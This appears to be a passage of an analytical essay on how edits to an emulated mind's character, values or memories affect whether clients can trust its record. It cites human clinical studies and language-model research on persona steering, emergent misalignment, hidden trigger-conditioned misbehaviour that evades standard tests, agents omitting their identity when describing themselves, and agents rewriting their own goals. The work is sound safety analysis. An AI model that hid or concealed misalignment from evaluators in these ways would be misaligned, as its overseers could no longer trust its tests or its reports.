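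People tend to overestimate how fixed personality is. Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, asked 887 Americans how much 25 characteristics change over a lifetime, and the respondents put the five main personality traits among the most stable. The researchers then examined panel data on 166,971 people in four countries, where these traits changed about as much as life satisfaction or income. But average conscientiousness, the most changeable of the five, moved by only about 0.026 standard deviations a year. At that pace it would take about 39 years to move by one standard deviation, even if every yearly change went in the same direction. Individuals can change faster than the average for their age, but an edit could produce a shift of one standard deviation between two audits.

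Values are somewhat less settled in early adulthood than later. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* uses a German panel whose members were about 21 in 1990. Correlations between successive surveys rose from around 0.5 at the start to between 0.64 and 0.72, for the values shown, when the members were in their forties. Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, followed 2,875 Australian adults for two years and found that the values people considered more important were also more stable. Traits were about equally stable whether they were strong or weak. A human accountant who considers honesty very important is therefore likely to keep valuing it, but someone editing an emulated mind could change even its most important values.

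A bad record also becomes less predictive with time. *Scarlet Letters and Recidivism* (Megan Kurlychek, Robert Brame and Shawn Bushway, 2006) compared people who had an old arrest with people who had none. An arrest predicted new offences strongly at first, but after six or seven clean years the risk came close to, but did not quite match, that of people without a record. *Redemption in the Presence of Widespread Criminal Background Checks* (Alfred Blumstein and Kiminori Nakamura, 2009) followed people whose first arrest was in New York State in 1980. Among those arrested at 18, the risk of another arrest fell to that of the general population of the same age after 7.7 years for robbery, 4.3 years for aggravated assault and 3.8 years for burglary.

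Some of these people had changed as they grew up. Selection also matters, because people still inclined to crime tend to reoffend early, so those with seven clean years are more likely to have stopped. In both cases, the clean years are evidence because a persistent offender would probably have offended during them. The indifferent accountant's clean years are not evidence of this kind if she has never had a chance to steal more than 50 units.

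### Sudden changes in human patients

Human character can also change within months, through drugs or damage to the brain. Doctors treat Parkinson's disease with dopamine agonists, which mimic the brain chemical dopamine and make movement easier. Daniel Weintraub and colleagues (2010) examined 3,090 patients in the United States and Canada for four impulse-control disorders: compulsive gambling, buying, sexual behaviour and eating. Of the patients taking an agonist, 17.1 percent had at least one of these disorders, compared with 6.9 percent of the others. The study assessed each patient only once, so it cannot by itself show that the drugs caused the difference, but the association remained after the researchers adjusted for other differences between the groups.

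After a lifetime of being careful with money, a man takes a drug that changes how strongly rewards pull at him, and he gambles away his savings. His family could have made few safer predictions than that he wouldn't do this. He may still love them as much as before and be horrified by what he is doing, so the change is closer to a personality edit than to a value edit. That distinction might not reassure an employer who had left him in charge of cash.

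Jeffrey Burns and Russell Swerdlow (2003) described a 40-year-old schoolteacher who developed a sexual interest in children, hid it, and was convicted after making advances to his stepdaughter. Shortly before his sentencing he went to hospital with a headache, and doctors found a large tumour pressing on his right orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that helps to restrain impulses. After surgeons removed it, he completed a treatment programme he had previously failed and returned home. Some months later the headaches came back and he began secretly collecting pornography again. A scan showed the tumour had regrown, and surgeons operated again.

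The behaviour went away with the tumour and returned with it, which is stronger evidence that the tumour caused it than a single change would be. But the man had been interested in pornography since his youth, so the tumour may have released an existing tendency rather than created a new one. He also still knew that what he was doing was wrong, so neither questions about right and wrong nor a review of his earlier career would have exposed him.

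Relatives seem to care most about moral changes. In *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols (2015) surveyed 248 family members of patients with frontotemporal dementia, Alzheimer's disease or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which mainly affects movement. They asked how much each patient still seemed like the same person. Damage to moral traits was the main predictor that a patient would seem like a different person. Other losses, including memory loss, had no measurable effect of their own. Frontotemporal dementia, which often makes patients callous or reckless, disrupted perceived identity the most.

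If clients judge as these relatives did, they would treat an accountant who had lost her scruples as a new person and stop relying on her record, but only if they noticed the loss. The relatives had lived with the patients and seen them in unguarded moments, whereas a client may see only the accountant's books and her friendly manner.

Clinical cases are a limited guide to deliberate edits. Tumours and dementia are crude and usually leave other signs. Burns and Swerdlow's patient had headaches and could no longer copy simple drawings, but a competent editor would try to avoid such clues. Doctors also learn mostly about changes that cause trouble, so a patient who became a little less honest would be unlikely to appear in a journal. And doctors have no snapshot of the earlier brain, so they can't work out exactly what changed. The cases show that a person's conduct can change drastically while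 their name, skills and most of their memories stay the same, but they don't show whether anyone could remove a single value and leave everything else intact.

### Editing character in language models

Researchers can make deliberate edits to language models, and can test the same model before and after. One method uses "persona vectors", which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains how it works. Researchers start with a description of a trait, such as flattery. They collect answers in which the model shows the trait and answers in which it does not, and record the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it works. They average the activations for each group and subtract:

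v = average with the trait − average without it.

Researchers edit a trait by adding a multiple of its vector v to the model's activations h while the model is running, so that h becomes h + αv. A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative one suppresses it. They can also monitor the trait without changing it by measuring how far the activations point in the direction of v.

This is the simplest form of personality edit, and setting α to zero reverses it. Some traits are harder to steer than others. *PERSONA* (2026) found that self-interest, which conflicts with the models' safety training, was hard to steer even at high values of α. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that simple traits, including power-seeking, were easy to steer, but whole identities were much harder. An editor might therefore be able to corrupt an accountant by steering only a simple trait.

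A longer-lasting method is fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The examples contained nothing about violence or politics, but the model then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. It recommended violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity. About a fifth of its answers to a selected set of questions were harmful. Betley and colleagues called this effect "emergent misalignment". It did not appear in a comparison model trained on examples in which users asked for insecure code for teaching purposes.

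Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI later reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), using bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. The researchers then compared activations before and after training, using a tool that breaks activations into about 2.1 million features. Ten features most strongly controlled the harmful behaviour, and the most effective was a "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

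Other work also points to shared mechanisms. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) steered single features in four other models, which made previously well-behaved models give harmful answers up to 62 percent of the time. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compared models after different narrow trainings and ranked their attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Three of the five highest-ranked locations were the same in every model.

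The training in these experiments targeted a habit, such as writing insecure code, but the result looked more like a change of values. One explanation is that the models had already learned to represent malicious characters, and narrow training made one of those characters more active.

### Whether a small edit can be discounted

An accountant might tell her clients that she has only made herself a little bolder. How much they should still trust her record depends on whether an edit aimed at a small change also has small effects.

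Experiments disagree on how far one trait can be steered without changing others. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) tested five edits to one model, aimed at traits such as persistence and deference. All five mainly made the model act more on its own and defer less to the user. The persistence edit shifted persistence by 0.52 standard deviations and autonomy by 1.29. *PERSONA* also found that traits overlap, but it reports that the side effects are predictable. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites some studies that combine traits as if they were nearly independent and another that found the directions for the five main personality traits to be entangled.

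The size of the side effects also varies greatly between models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models on each of thirteen narrow datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour outside the subject of the training. Their score is

(rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before),

so a rise from 20 to 60 percent counts as 0.5. The average ran from 0.565 for the most affected model to 0.001 for the least. Neither extreme is easy to interpret. The most affected model had also become less capable, so some of its bad answers may have been mistakes, and the training method may have reached too little of the least affected model to change it.

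Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, are more sceptical. They trained a single model in alternating rounds on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to cure it, and it then resisted further corruption. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, they could corrupt the model again. They did reproduce emergent misalignment, but their results suggest that seemingly unimportant features of the training data can determine how far a change spreads and how long it lasts.

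A client therefore cannot judge an edit by its description. Suppose she was 95 percent sure that her accountant would be honest with the payroll, and the accountant then tells her about an edit for boldness. She believes that one in ten such edits also damages the accountant's scruples, and that a damaged accountant has only a 50 percent chance of being honest. Her confidence falls to 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 90.5 percent. Her doubt has nearly doubled, from 5 to 9.5 percent, even though the edit most likely did only what the accountant said.

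She could test the edited accountant to regain her confidence, but ordinary tests may miss the damage. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless. The model gave no harmful answers to the standard questions. It sometimes gave harmful answers when the researchers reworded those questions to mention fish or the sea, and a remark about feeling bored on a fishing trip drew one 8.7 percent of the time.

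The same pattern appeared with insecure code. When 20 percent of the training data was insecure code and the rest was helpful conversation, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to fewer than 0.4 percent of the standard questions, so an inspector who asked a hundred of them would probably have seen no harmful answers. When the instructions asked for the answer in the form of computer code, the rate rose to 22.3 percent.

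These results are the closest experimental parallel to a value edit that doesn't change everyday behavior. The indifferent accountant misbehaves when the gain is large enough, whereas the models misbehaved when something in the situation resembled their training. To detect the problem in either case, a tester has to know which situations to try.

Similarly, a repair can look complete when it isn't. Wang and colleagues found that training on 200 harmless examples completely suppressed the misbehaviour of a model trained on insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 helpful examples, but could still bring the misbehaviour back with prompts that resembled code. A low overall score for misbehaviour can also hide damage. When Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of models with identical scores on a standard set of eight questions, 68 percent of the pairs differed by more than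 0.2 on at least one kind of bad behaviour. The differences were often in deception, which would particularly matter to an accountant's clients.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that they could use a model's activations on particular questions before narrow training to predict how it would score on those questions afterward. If something similar worked for emulations, an editor might learn which edits were risky for a given mind before making them.

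### From language models to emulated brains

It is uncertain how much of this would apply to an emulation, but the Parkinson's patients are some evidence that it would. Their drugs were meant to improve movement, but acted on a chemical that the brain also uses to respond to rewards, so they also affected gambling, shopping and eating. When one mechanism serves several purposes, an edit aimed at one can affect the others.

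The method behind persona vectors might also work on emulations. It needs recordings of activity with and without a trait, which an emulation's operator could collect, but not a full understanding of the mind. That is a reason to doubt Hanson's assumption that poor understanding would limit editors to a few tweaks. But nobody knows whether a human brain represents honesty or boldness as a direction that an editor could add or subtract.

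There are also reasons to expect an emulation's character to be harder to disrupt than a language model's. A language model learns from the writing of millions of people and can imitate many characters. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for the sources of the harmful features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Narrow training may therefore only need to move the model from one character it already knows to another. A person can imagine a villain, but decades of habit and feeling keep her own character stable. An emulated accountant who remembered twenty years of caring about her clients might also notice that the feeling had gone, and report it if she still cared enough.

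Most of the experiments also graded models' written answers to questions. Recommending fraud is not the same as committing it, and clients need to predict what an accountant will do. The clinical evidence is better in this respect because the patients actually lost their savings or committed crimes.

Experiments on single edits also don't show what happens when edits accumulate. In *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) use the term "intent drift" for a gradual shift in an AI system's priorities over successive updates, and caution that findings such as emergent misalignment do not establish it. An accountant who edited herself slightly every month would judge each proposed edit by the values the previous one had left her with, so she could approve every edit and still end up with a character she would have rejected at the start.

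## Editing memory

A memory edit directly changes what an emulated mind remembers. It can harm an emulated accountant's clients even if it leaves her temperament and values alone, because her good character only helps them if she also knows what she has promised and what went wrong the last time she took a risk with their money. Clients might overlook this and think memory edits the least worrying kind.

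An editor could change several kinds of memory separately. Episodic memory, the memory of events, lets the accountant relive the afternoon when an auditor first queried her books. Knowledge of facts about herself lets her say when she qualified, or that she is cautious, without recalling any particular day. Learned dispositions are habits and reactions she has acquired through experience, such as telephoning a supplier to check new bank details before she pays.

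A learned disposition can outlast the memory of the event that caused it. In 1911 the Swiss psychologist Édouard Claparède described a patient with amnesia who forgot him between meetings. He once hid a pin in his hand and pricked her as they shook hands. She soon forgot the incident, but afterwards she pulled her hand back when he offered his and could not properly explain why.

### What people with amnesia keep

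People with amnesia offer a partial test of whether losing memories changes how someone behaves, and much of what they were like before seems to survive.

*Self-Knowledge of an Amnesic Patient* (Klein, Loftus and Kihlstrom, 1996) describes W.J., a student who fell and hit her head in 1995 and lost her memory of the previous six or seven months, including her first term at college. Five days after the fall, the researchers read her 24 words and asked her to recall, for each one, something that had happened to her in the past six months. She recalled no events, while students with normal memories answered 96 percent of the time. She then rated how well each of 80 adjectives described her since she had come to college. Four weeks later her memories had returned, and she rated herself again. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.74, compared with 0.78 for two women who had lost no memories.

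W.J. seems to have known something about her recent character that she could not have worked out from the events she remembered. Her ratings of her high-school self correlated at only 0.53 with her later ratings of herself at college, so she was probably not just guessing from what she remembered of high school.

Another patient, K.C., permanently lost his memory of every event in his life after a motorcycle accident in 1981. Endel Tulving (1993) asked him to rate his own traits on two occasions, and Klein and colleagues report that his answers agreed with each other 78 percent of the time and with his mother's ratings 73 percent of the time. The accident also changed his personality from thrill-seeking and extroverted to tranquil and reserved, according to *Memory as Social Glue*. *Preserved Self-Evaluation in Amnesia Supports Access to the Self through Introspective Computation* (Juskenaite,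 Quinette and colleagues, 2016) points out that his ratings matched his mother's view of his new personality, not his old one. He had somehow learned what he was now like without remembering anything he had done since the accident. His personality change is weak evidence that losing memories alters character, because the accident damaged many parts of his brain, including areas involved in emotion.

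Knowledge of one's traits can survive even when knowledge of other facts does not. *Sameness and the self* (Klein, 2014) describes D.B., a 79-year-old man who could not recall anything he had ever done after cardiac arrest deprived his brain of oxygen. He had forgotten the year of his birth and thought that the British had discovered America in 1812. Yet he described his own personality much as his daughter, who lived with him, described it, though he could no longer describe hers accurately.

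Describing one's character correctly is only indirect evidence of how one will behave. Choices about money come closer to what the accountant's clients need to know. Most people discount future rewards, valuing them less the longer they have to wait. *Future decision-making without episodic mental time travel* (Kwan, Craver and colleagues, 2011) found that K.C. did this as systematically as other people, and within the normal range, although he could not imagine his own future any better than he could recall his past. *Cueing the personal future to reduce discounting in intertemporal choice* (Kwan, Craver and colleagues) reports that other people with amnesia do not discount abnormally steeply either. *Individuals with episodic amnesia are not stuck in time* (Craver, Kwan and colleagues, 2014) accordingly rejects the idea that such patients live only in the present.

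Discipline depends on this concern for the future. In the earlier example, the indifferent accountant stole only when she could take more than 50 units. If amnesia halved the weight she gave to future income, she would steal whenever she could take more than 25. The evidence from K.C. suggests that losing her memories of events would not have this effect.

Amnesia does change some choices. *Gender-Specific Differences in the Relationship between Autobiographical Memory and Intertemporal Choice* describes an experiment in which imagining spending a future reward made healthy people more willing to wait for it, but not people with amnesia. In other experiments, though, most amnesic patients did respond to similar prompts. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of brain injuries, reports a clearer difference in a card game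 in which players must learn which decks pay best over time. Patients with damage to the hippocampus, a region essential for forming new memories of events, never came to prefer the better decks, even with no delay between choices. These patients never learned the lesson, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of losing a lesson learned long ago. But it suggests that stopping an emulation from retaining new experiences could do more damage than removing old ones.

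Memory loss can also come with uncertainty about one's own character. *Retrograde amnesia abolishes the self-reference effect in anterograde memory* (Stendardi, De Luca and colleagues, 2023) describes S.G., a man who had lost memories of his past after his brain went short of oxygen. He was less certain than other people about which traits described him.

On balance, a client who relies on the accountant's general caution or patience has little reason to fear that the accountant will lose it by forgetting old events. However, the patients lost memories indiscriminately, through injury, while an editor could delete a particular memory to change what the accountant does.

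### How precisely anyone can edit a memory

Researchers can already do something like memory editing in mice. They look for the engram, the physical trace that a memory leaves in the brain. In 2013 Steve Ramirez, Xu Liu and colleagues altered mice so that cells in the hippocampus active during a particular experience would later respond to light. They let the mice explore a harmless box. Then they put the mice in a different box and shocked them while shining light on the cells that had been active in the first one. When the mice returned to the first box, they froze in fear, although they had never been shocked there.

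Gisella Vetere and colleagues (2019) gave mice a memory of a smell they had never encountered. They stimulated cells that respond to that smell at the same time as pathways that signal something good or bad. The mice later sought out or avoided the smell, depending on the pathway. In 2025 Davide Coda and colleagues edited the chemical marks that control a single gene in engram cells. This let them weaken or strengthen the expression of a fear memory, and they could also reverse the change.

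Finding a memory in a scan might still be hard. Marco Uytiepo and colleagues (2025) mapped the connections of mouse neurons that had been active during learning and found that these neurons were not especially likely to connect with one another, so an editor could not rely on finding a memory by looking for a cluster of tightly linked cells. The mouse experiments also involve simple reactions. A mouse that freezes has learned to fear a place, but researchers can't ask it whether it remembers being hurt there.

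The results in humans are weaker. Some researchers think that recalling a memory makes it unstable for a few hours, until the brain stores it again, a process they call reconsolidation. Merel Kindt, Marieke Soeter and Bram Vervliet (2009) taught volunteers to expect a shock when they saw a picture of a spider. The next day, the researchers gave some of the volunteers propranolol, a drug for high blood pressure, and showed them the picture again. A day later, the picture no longer strengthened these volunteers' startle response, but they still knew that a shock used to follow it. Claparède's patient showed the opposite pattern and kept the reaction but forgot the event.

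Several attempts to repeat this result have failed, including some that Kindt's own group reported in 2014 and 2022. The original effect may depend on conditions that nobody has identified, or it may never have been reliable. Marijn Kroes and colleagues (2014) found an effect on memory of events in patients who were having electroconvulsive therapy for depression. The patients learned two picture stories and were reminded of one just before treatment. A day later, their answers to questions about that story were no better than guesses. Inducing a seizure is a crude way to remove a memory, and the study was small.

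Unlike these researchers, an emulation's editor could record the activity of every simulated cell while the accountant recalled an event, try out an edit on a copy, question the copy and start again. But one event usually appears in many memories. If the editor removed the memory of a theft, the accountant might still remember the holiday she paid for with the stolen money, and wonder how she had afforded it.

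### What each edit does to the record

Suppose the accountant stole 40 units from a client ten years ago and nobody found out. If she erases the memory of the theft, she is still the sort of person who would steal 40 units when it seemed safe. Her clean record is as misleading to clients after the edit as it was before. But the edit removes a way of correcting the record, because she can no longer confess or let something slip. It may also make a second theft more likely, if remorse over the first had been holding her back.

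Erasing her memory of the old theft has less effect on discipline. She no longer worries that someone will discover it, but she still fears the next audit. The client's bank statements are unchanged, so an investigator could still catch her, and the accusation would astonish her.

Erasing the memory of a promise can make an honest person break her word. The accountant has promised a client not to work for his main competitor. Somebody deletes the memory, the competitor offers her a job, and she accepts, unaware that she is breaking a promise. Suppose she keeps 99 percent of the promises she remembers, and happens to do what she promised 30 percent of the time when the memory has been erased. If there is a one-in-ten chance that someone has erased a given promise, the probability that she keeps it falls to 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.3, or about 92 percent. Her record of keeping promises is accurate,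 but it only shows how she treats promises she knows about.

If clients refused to accept forgetting as an excuse, the threat of losing them could deter her from having the memory of a promise erased, though it cannot deter her from breaking a promise she doesn't know she made. Contract law already works roughly this way, since a supplier who forgets a delivery date is still liable for missing it. Clients can also protect themselves with little effort by writing promises down and sending reminders. Informal understandings are harder to protect because often nobody has a written record of them.

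A punishment or a hard lesson can affect conduct through the memory of the event and through the habits it created, so the result of erasing it depends on how much the editor removes. Early in her career, the accountant paid a forged invoice, lost three clients over it and began telephoning suppliers to check invoices. If the editor deletes only her memory of the event, she may keep telephoning out of habit, in which case her recent record still predicts what she will do. If the editor also deletes the habit, her record from before the forged invoice becomes a better predictor than her record since.

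Erasing the memory of a punishment also weakens discipline by changing what she expects. She may expect a one in ten chance of discovery mainly because she remembers being caught once. Without that memory, she might expect one in fifty. The smallest theft worth her while then falls from 50 units to 10, although the audits are just as strict. Clients would therefore gain little from punishing an emulation that could delete the experience afterwards, except as a warning to others.

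False memories can misdirect someone whose character and habits are intact. An editor who wants the payroll money could give the accountant a memory of phoning the client's finance director and being told to send all payments to a new account. Because she would remember making the call, she would see no reason to call again. She would send the money to a thief even though her record correctly describes her as someone who pays only after checking. The fear of losing her clients would not stop her, because she would believe she was following their instructions.

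People can create false memories in others without direct access to their brains. Julia Shaw and Stephen Porter (2015) used leading interviews to persuade students that they had committed a crime as teenagers, and judged that 70 percent came to remember it. Kimberley Wade and colleagues (2018) applied stricter criteria to the same data and put the figure at 26 to 30 percent, because many of the students had come to believe they committed the crime without remembering it. Either way, an emulation's honest testimony about its own past would need supporting documents that the editor could not access.

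### Denying an edit sincerely

The most troublesome memory to erase may be the memory of having been edited. Somebody removes the accountant's concern for her clients, and then her memory of agreeing to the change. When a client asks whether anyone has edited her, she says no and believes it. She would pass an honesty test, because it checks for signs that a speaker doesn't believe what she is saying.

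A client might initially believe that one in five emulated accountants has had a harmful edit. She asks each candidate whether they have had one, and all of them deny it. She checks their answers with a test that catches 90 percent of lies and wrongly flags 10 percent of honest answers. The table shows how likely it is that a candidate who passes has had a harmful edit.

| Edited accountants who no longer remember the edit | Chance that a candidate who passes has had a harmful edit |
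|---|---|
| None | 2.7% |
| Half | 12.2% |
| All | 20% |

In the last row, she learns nothing from the test. Even a test that never made a mistake would hardly help. The figure in the middle row would still be about 11 percent, because the edited candidates who passed would all believe what they said.

The possibility of memory editing also makes unedited accountants less credible. One of them might correctly swear that nobody has edited her mind, but she cannot know this from memory alone. Her word about her own history is worth no more than that of an edited accountant who has forgotten the edit, so her clients need evidence from outside her memory, such as an inspection of her files.

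Questions about the present might work better than questions about the past. Juskenaite and colleagues suggest that people can judge their own traits by imagining a situation and noticing how they feel inclined to act, a process they call introspective computation. An accountant who had lost her concern for clients might then notice something odd when a client asked what she would do if she could take the payroll unseen. If she noticed and lied about it, there would be a lie for an honesty test to detect. Juskenaite and colleagues present introspective computation as a hypothesis, though. The best test would be to question patients soon after their personality changed, before they had time to learn about the change in other ways, but the researchers knew of no study that had done so.

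There is also evidence that people can honestly describe a character they no longer have. *Who Are You?* followed seven patients who had lost the ability to form new memories of facts and events. They rated their own personalities consistently over a year, but their caregivers rated them differently. The two agreed more closely when the caregivers described the patients as they had been before their injuries. K.R., a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom Juskenaite and colleagues discuss, likewise described her former personality and was unaware that it had changed.

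An edited accountant could be in a similar position even if she remembered new events perfectly. An editor who changed her values could leave in place her old belief that she is honest. She would normally correct that belief by noticing how she now behaves, but if she acts differently in only one dealing in a thousand, she has almost as little evidence of the change as her clients do.

How a client phrases the question also matters, at least with AI agents. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Identity Is More Than Recall*, gave sixteen invented identities to three models in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 series. Each identity included a "parent", an earlier identity from which the agent descended. When asked directly, the agents named the parent in all 48 cases. When asked for four sentences about who they were and where they came from, they named it in only one of 48 answers. Leaving out known information is different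 from sincerely denying it, but the two could look the same to a client who only asked an emulation to talk about herself. The test covered one company's models, with one answer per question, and each agent could read its identity from a file, so it is a loose parallel to a mind that has to remember.

### Restoring a snapshot, whole or in part

Restoring an old snapshot makes several of these edits at once. If an operator stops the accountant in June and restarts her from a March snapshot, she forgets three months of promises and lessons, as well as any thefts and any edits to her memory during that time. He might do this to hide something, or do it regularly to keep her from changing.

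Restoring the accountant also removes any harmful edit made since March. Her record up to March still describes her well, but the record from March to June describes someone with experiences she has never had. She would notice the missing months as soon as she saw a calendar. She would sincerely deny the restoration only if somebody hid the date or filled the gap with false memories.

A dishonest accountant could exploit this. She could steal in May, leave the money where her restored self would find it, and arrange to be restored in June to her state from March. The restored accountant would not remember the theft, but she would still have the disposition that led to it and might steal again the next year. Clients who kept their own records could still hold her responsible, but that threat would deter her in May only if she cared enough about what happened to her restored self.

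Restoring only part of a mind is less predictable. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, tested this on an AI agent built from a language model, a written description of its character and a store of memories. The original description called for careful answers that acknowledged uncertainty. Tallam replaced it with one that called for short, decisive answers and few caveats. In one version of the experiment, the agent then talked repeatedly with users who rewarded speed and confidence, and it could store those exchanges. Finally, Tallam restored the original description but left the memories in place.

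The agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, then answered five difficult questions about work, including how to handle a suspicious payment and whether to approve a supplier's contract. A second model, GPT-4.1, scored the answers. In the table, "edited trait" measures how strongly the answers showed the short, decisive style, and "fit" measures how well they matched the description in use at the time.

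| Condition | Bias towards action | Thoroughness | Awareness of uncertainty | Edited trait | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original description, no memories | 3.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, no memories | 6.0 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, with memories | 6.4 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Original description restored, memories kept | 5.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.6 |

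The edit raised the trait score from 2.0 to 7.0, and restoring the description brought it down only to 5.4. The share of the change that remained was

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68,

or about two-thirds. On thoroughness and awareness of uncertainty, about 94 percent of the change remained. Anyone who read only the agent's description would have thought it was back to normal. Tallam argues that a reviewer can read an agent's memories too, but cannot easily tell how strongly they will affect its decisions, and that an edit becomes harder to undo the longer it has been shaping what the agent remembers.

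This was a small experiment, with five tasks, one family of models and another model from that family as judge. It also doesn't show how much the original edit mattered, because Tallam did not test an agent that met the same users under its original description. The stored exchanges came from users who wanted quick, confident answers, and might have made the agent hasty even without the edited description.

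A follow-up pilot used ten tasks and small models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and measured how far each answer was from the original agent's answer, without a judge. By the more reliable of its two measures, the distance after the description was restored averaged 78 percent of what it had been before for one model and 80 percent for the other. But the memories in this pilot were fifty general technical questions and answers that Tallam had written in advance, so they could not have carried over anything from the edit. The remaining difference may only show that adding any long text changes a model's answers. Tallam acknowledges that the pilot cannot separate these explanations and has planned a larger study to do so.

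If Tallam had also cleared the memories, the model would have received the same input as at the start, and its behaviour would have returned to normal apart from random variation. That would be like restoring a complete snapshot. Restoring the accountant's old values but keeping her recent memories would be closer to the experiment. The amnesia cases give some reason to expect a better result with her, because much of a person's character does not seem to depend on remembered events, whereas a language model's stored text feeds directly into each answer. Still, even with her old caution restored, she would remember that three months of boldness had brought in new clients, and she might decide to be bold again.

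## Why an emulated mind would edit itself, or refuse to

In the models of hidden replacement, a good record loses little of its value if changes are rare but much of it if they are common. How common they would be depends on what editors can do and who wants the edits. The accountant has strong reasons to refuse some edits and accept others, and other people may have reasons to edit her against her will.

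### What editors could do

Hanson's "limited set of tweaks" could still be large, since he describes an economy with 1,000 useful ones. If any two could be combined, there would be almost 500,000 pairs. One tweak that weakened the accountant's scruples would be enough to mislead her clients.

Editors could also search for tweaks without understanding how they work. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, imagines controlled experiments on thousands or millions of copies of one emulation. Experimenters could alter the software to imitate the effects of drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes, see which copies worked best, and use those as templates for the next round. Shulman expects most alterations to leave a copy impaired or mentally ill. The search could still succeed, because the experimenters would delete the failures and reuse the hardware. If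 one alteration in 10,000 were useful, a million trials would find about 100.

The accountant could hardly do this alone, because she would need a lot of hardware and copies of herself who were willing to let her delete them. Shulman expects such experiments to be run by "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Most emulations would therefore probably get their edits from someone else and rely on the supplier's description of what each edit does.

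The supplier might not know either. An organisation that selects for fast bookkeeping would keep a tweak that made the accountant 10 percent faster but indifferent to her clients, unless it happened to test for indifference.

### Judging a change by present values

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent system would try to preserve its goals, because it is more likely to achieve a goal if its future self keeps pursuing it. Suppose someone offers to remove the accountant's concern for her clients. She expects that she would then steal from them without minding. She still cares about them when she makes the decision, so she refuses.

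Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned this argument into a theorem. At each step, their agent chooses an action and also the policy, or complete rule for choosing actions, that it will follow next. What they call a "realistic" agent values each option as

expected value of u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + ...,

where u₁, u₂ and so on measure how good each later step is by the agent's present values, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives less weight to steps further away. The agent also predicts those steps correctly, on the assumption that the edited policy will choose its later actions. If such an agent starts out choosing optimally, every policy it later adopts is also optimal by its original values. It may still edit itself, for example to think faster, but only in ways that cost nothing by those values.

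An agent reliably protects its values only if it judges the future by its present values and accounts for how an edit would change its later actions. If it ignores the effect on its later actions, it is indifferent to edits and may damage itself by accident. If it judges the future by whatever values it will have then, it has a reason to switch to values that are easier to satisfy. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess program that finds a bug through which it can rewrite its own goal. The program makes every position count as a perfect result, and then has no reason to play well.

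The theorem also applies to bad values. An accountant who is honest only because she fears audits has as much reason to protect her greed as a conscientious accountant has to protect her scruples. The theorem also assumes that the agent has one consistent set of values, but a person may want both money and a clear conscience and be tempted to remove whichever desire is in the way.

The model also assumes that the world responds only to what the agent does, not to how it has edited itself, and this assumption matters even more for emulations. In the model, nobody pays the agent to accept an edit, punishes it for refusing one, or treats it differently after looking at its files. An emulation could face all three, and the theorem does not cover them.

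### How small edits could add up

Real minds also make mistakes. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied agents whose choices fall slightly short of the best available. Each step is worth between 0 and 1 to the agent, so its whole future is worth at most 1/(1 − γ). If its initial policy, including all the edits that follow from it, costs at most ε compared with the best policy, the expected loss as measured at step t can be as large as

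min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ)).

This happens because the agent discounts later losses. A loss of δ that begins t − 1 steps from now counts as only γᵗ⁻¹δ today, so a large loss far in the future can look small. If γ is 0.9, the whole future is worth at most 10. With an error of 0.01, the agent could lose about 0.08 after 20 steps, 0.68 after 40, and everything after 66. A more patient mind, with a higher γ, is safer from this kind of drift. With γ at 0.99 and an error of the same relative size, losing everything would take about 690 steps.

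Errors of knowledge do not build up in this way. Tětek and colleagues show that an agent's possible loss does not grow over time if it chooses perfectly but is slightly wrong about the world or about the right values. An accountant who overestimates how much her clients like boldness would stay a little too bold, but she would have no reason to edit herself into someone worse by her own standards.

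That is less reassuring for an emulation, because the agent in the model knows exactly which policy each edit will install. An accountant who buys an edit for boldness may not know that it also damages her scruples. But the growing losses are a worst case, and the model leaves out anyone who might notice the problem and correct it.

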